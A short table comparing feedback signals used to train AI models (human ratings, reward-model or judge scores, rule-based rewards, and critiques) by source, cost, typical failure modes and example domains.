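| Score on a scale | A person | Seconds per robot clip, plus clear instructions | Drift, different uses of the scale | Simulated robots, translation with careful raters |
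| Score from a model | A reward model or judge | Computing for every answer, plus human ratings or criteria | Over-optimisation | Chat, medical questions |
| Rule-based reward | A program | Little computing, but people must supply answers or tests | Rejected correct answers, gaps in tests | Mathematics, code |
| Critique | A person or a model | About 3 minutes per summary, or an extra model call | Vague, mistaken or ignored comments | Summaries, logic puzzles, correcting robots |
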